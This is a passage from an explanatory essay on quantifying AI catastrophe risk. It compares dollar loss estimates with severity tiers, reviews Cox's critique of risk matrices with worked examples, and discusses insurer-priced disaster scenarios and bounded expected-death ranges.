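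Either-or thresholds also miss combined harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that 49 deaths and $999 million of damage apparently wouldn't be a problem. At the official value of a life, the harm would total about $1.7 billion. One remedy is to add the fractions of each threshold, here 49/50 + 999/1,000 = 1.98, and count any event whose total exceeds 1. This openly treats one death as equal to $20 million of damage, so people can dispute the figure.

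The prices also change over time. The official value of a life was $9.1 million in 2012 and will reach $20 million around 2035 if it keeps growing at the same pace. Inflation will push more events over a fixed $1 billion threshold, so the tier's exceedance frequency will rise even if AI becomes no more dangerous. Designers can avoid this by stating the threshold in the prices of a fixed year.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows a single grid for different kinds of loss if analysts can express them all in common terms, such as money. Modellers who reject any exchange rate between harms can publish a separate set of frequencies for each kind. One option will then dominate another less often, because it has to be at least as good on deaths, financial losses and every other harm.

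### Cox's case against risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a 2008 paper by the risk analyst Tony Cox, is the best-known criticism of ordinal risk ratings. A risk matrix is a grid of probability and severity bands, like the one in the six-level AI method. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes fewer than 10%. They can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

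A risk grid with four cells can lead people to deal first with the risk that has less expected harm. Suppose probability and impact both run from 0 to 1, and a risk is "high" if both numbers are above 0.5, "low" if both are below, and "medium" otherwise. A risk with a probability of 0.9 and an impact of 0.45 is medium, and its expected harm is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. A risk with 0.55 for both is high, but its expected harm is only 0.3025.

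The results are worse when severe events are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are. Suppose every risk's probability and impact add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a risk with a probability of 0.7 and an impact of 0.05 as medium, though its expected harm is only 0.035. It rates a risk with a probability of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35 as low, though its expected harm is 0.14. Every low risk in this example has a greater expected harm than every medium one, so the matrix is wrong whenever it compares a low risk with a medium one, which is worse than the 50% accuracy of a coin toss.

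Recolouring the cells can't remove these errors. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that risks with the same expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the cell borders are horizontal and vertical. The curve therefore has to cut through cells.

Cox's minimum requirements for a matrix were that every red risk should be larger than every green one, and that a small increase in probability and impact shouldn't turn a green risk red without passing through yellow. He also wanted equal risks to have the same colour, at least at the extremes. Only one pattern for a three-by-three grid meets these conditions. The bottom row and left column are green, the top right cell is red and the rest are yellow.

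This pattern rates the worst possible catastrophe green if its probability is in the lowest band, because that band includes probabilities close to zero. An AI regulator would probably want to know whether the probability was 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion before accepting that rating.

Much of Cox's criticism does not apply to tier frequencies, because only severity is grouped into bands and each tier keeps its own numerical frequency. His complaint that one rating can cover very different risks still applies within a tier. The other errors he identified would return if a regulator turned the frequencies into a single colour for each AI system.

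Matrices have defenders. Even *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which agrees with Cox, says people like them because they are simple, intuitive and usable with little or no data. Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme, replied to the Eight to Late post that his team defined each level in engineering terms and used the grid to decide what to do about each risk, without multiplying probability by impact. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined Cox's worse-than-random result using data on tainted blood, accept that a matrix can help people discuss risks and separate high ones from low ones.

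These replies are convincing for a first sorting of risks but weaker for a choice like the one between options A and B, where the answer depends on the size of the steps. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) tries to fix the method for public warnings by starting from probability forecasts of a hazard's severity or impact. Forecasters can then check the warnings against what happened, which is hard to do with a colour that has no stated probability.

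### The case for dollars

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that insurers price imaginary AI disasters, as they already price imaginary attacks each year under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. In the 2026 terrorism scenario, hijackers crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers receive the exact coordinates and an assumption about how quickly the cloud service recovers. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, had an estimated loss of more than $240 billion.

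The programme has required all but the smallest insurers to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. It costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. War games about AI already exist, but Carpenter and colleagues point out that they don't regularly produce estimates of the total loss. Insurers have the staff and experience to make such estimates, and are used to having their own money at stake.

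An AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, which would make it much harder to price than one attack on Virginia. Carpenter and colleagues reply that much of the damage would be of kinds that insurers already estimate, whether or not AI caused it. They also note that insuring against terrorism seemed hopeless in the autumn of 2001, but a working market exists now. They expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters.

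The proposal is worth trying, but it would fill only part of an event table. The terrorism exercise estimates how much a scenario would cost if it happened, not how often to expect it. An AI version would need to estimate frequency separately, which is probably harder. At one scenario a year, building a useful set of events would also take a very long time.

Insured losses leave out much of the harm, too. The 2024 scenario, the radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, covered property damage, interrupted business and claims for injured workers. A bystander's death or a loss of trust in government would hardly affect the estimate. A dollar model of AI risk based on such estimates would be most accurate for harms that companies already insure.

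Unlike tiers, dollar estimates of harm can be compared with a budget. A finance ministry deciding whether to spend $2 billion on AI safety needs to know roughly how much harm the spending would prevent, and it can't work that out from a forecast that tier 4 events would become half as frequent.

### The case for tiers

For some harms, a dollar figure is barely more than a guess. Any dollar estimate for an AI-assisted seizure of power would depend on assumptions that other experts could reasonably reject. Placing the event in a tier requires less precision, because an expert may still be able to judge whether it would be worse than a regional power failure.

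Dollar values also stop being useful for the largest disasters. The value of a statistical life comes from small changes in many people's risk of death. Multiplying that value, $14.2 million, by 8 billion people gives about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times what the world economy produces in a year. No one could pay that sum or usefully compare it with a budget. If an average annual loss included human extinction, extinction would account for almost all of it.

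Tier frequencies also let people with different values use the same model. A regulator who thinks each tier is 20 times as bad as the one below can calculate expected harm from the published frequencies, and so can one who prefers a factor of five. If a modeller publishes only an average loss in dollars, readers can't replace the modeller's prices with their own. But the anchors still contain value judgements, which readers can't undo unless the modeller also reports each kind of harm separately.

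### Numerical anchors with stated bounds

Modellers can record the likely deaths, financial losses and other measurable effects of each simulated event, assign the event to a tier, and publish both the tier frequencies and the records. Each tier would have a lower and an upper bound for every countable harm, and written descriptions of harms that can't be counted.

The bounds give a range for expected harm. Suppose the tiers in the earlier example start at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths. Subtracting each exceedance frequency from the one below it gives option A 7 events a year in tier 1, 0.9 in tier 2, 0.09 in tier 3, 0.009 in tier 4 and 0.001 in tier 5. If every event kills the minimum for its tier, option A causes 44 deaths a year on average and option B causes 47.1. The maximum depends on where tier 5 ends:

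| Upper limit of tier 5 | Expected deaths per year, A | Expected deaths per year, B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 44 to 440 | 47.1 to 471 |
| Everyone alive (8 billion) | 44 to 8 million | 47.1 to 3.2 million |

With an upper limit of 100,000 deaths, the ranges are wide but usable, though they overlap too much to settle the choice. If the only limit is the world's population, the ranges are useless. Dividing the top tier would therefore help more than refining the frequencies of the lower ones. The frequencies of the new tiers would be rough guesses, but a reader could see how much of the expected harm came from the new tiers.

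The modellers could also publish the switching point for any two options whose curves cross, such as the 11.3 for options A and B. Officials could then debate that number directly.

Anyone who needs a dollar figure could calculate it as a last step. With tier 5 capped at 100,000 deaths, multiplying option A's 44 to 440 deaths by the official value of a life gives a cost of about $625 million to $6.2 billion a year.
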